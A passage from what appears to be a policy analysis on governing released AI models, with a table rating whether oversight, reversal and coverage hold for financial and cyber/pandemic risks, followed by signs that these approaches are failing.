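| 3. Can an authority see the event and act in time? | Partly. Inspectors can check a bank's loan decisions, but usually learn of an attack afterwards. | Partly. Regulators can test defences in advance, but repairs may take longer than the lag. |
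| 4. Can anyone undo the release? | Fails. Courts can compensate some victims, but not recall the model. | Fails for the model. Backups can undo some damage to computers, but nothing brings back people killed in a pandemic. |
| 5. Who is still covered if determined users go round, and do they cause the harm? | Holds for unfair or careless decisions by firms. Fails for rare attacks by people who ignore the law. | Partly. Well-funded organisations are ready first, and attackers can choose the others. |

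Several signs would show that these approaches are failing:

- Police record more AI-assisted attacks each year but identify suspects in a shrinking share of them.
- The number of serious flaws that maintainers have confirmed but not repaired keeps growing.
- Attackers break in through flaws whose repairs have been available for months.
- Independent testers use a newly published model against a sample of willing hospitals and schools, and get in as easily as they did a year earlier.
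- The measured lag falls below the time that the slowest essential organisations need for access and repairs combined.
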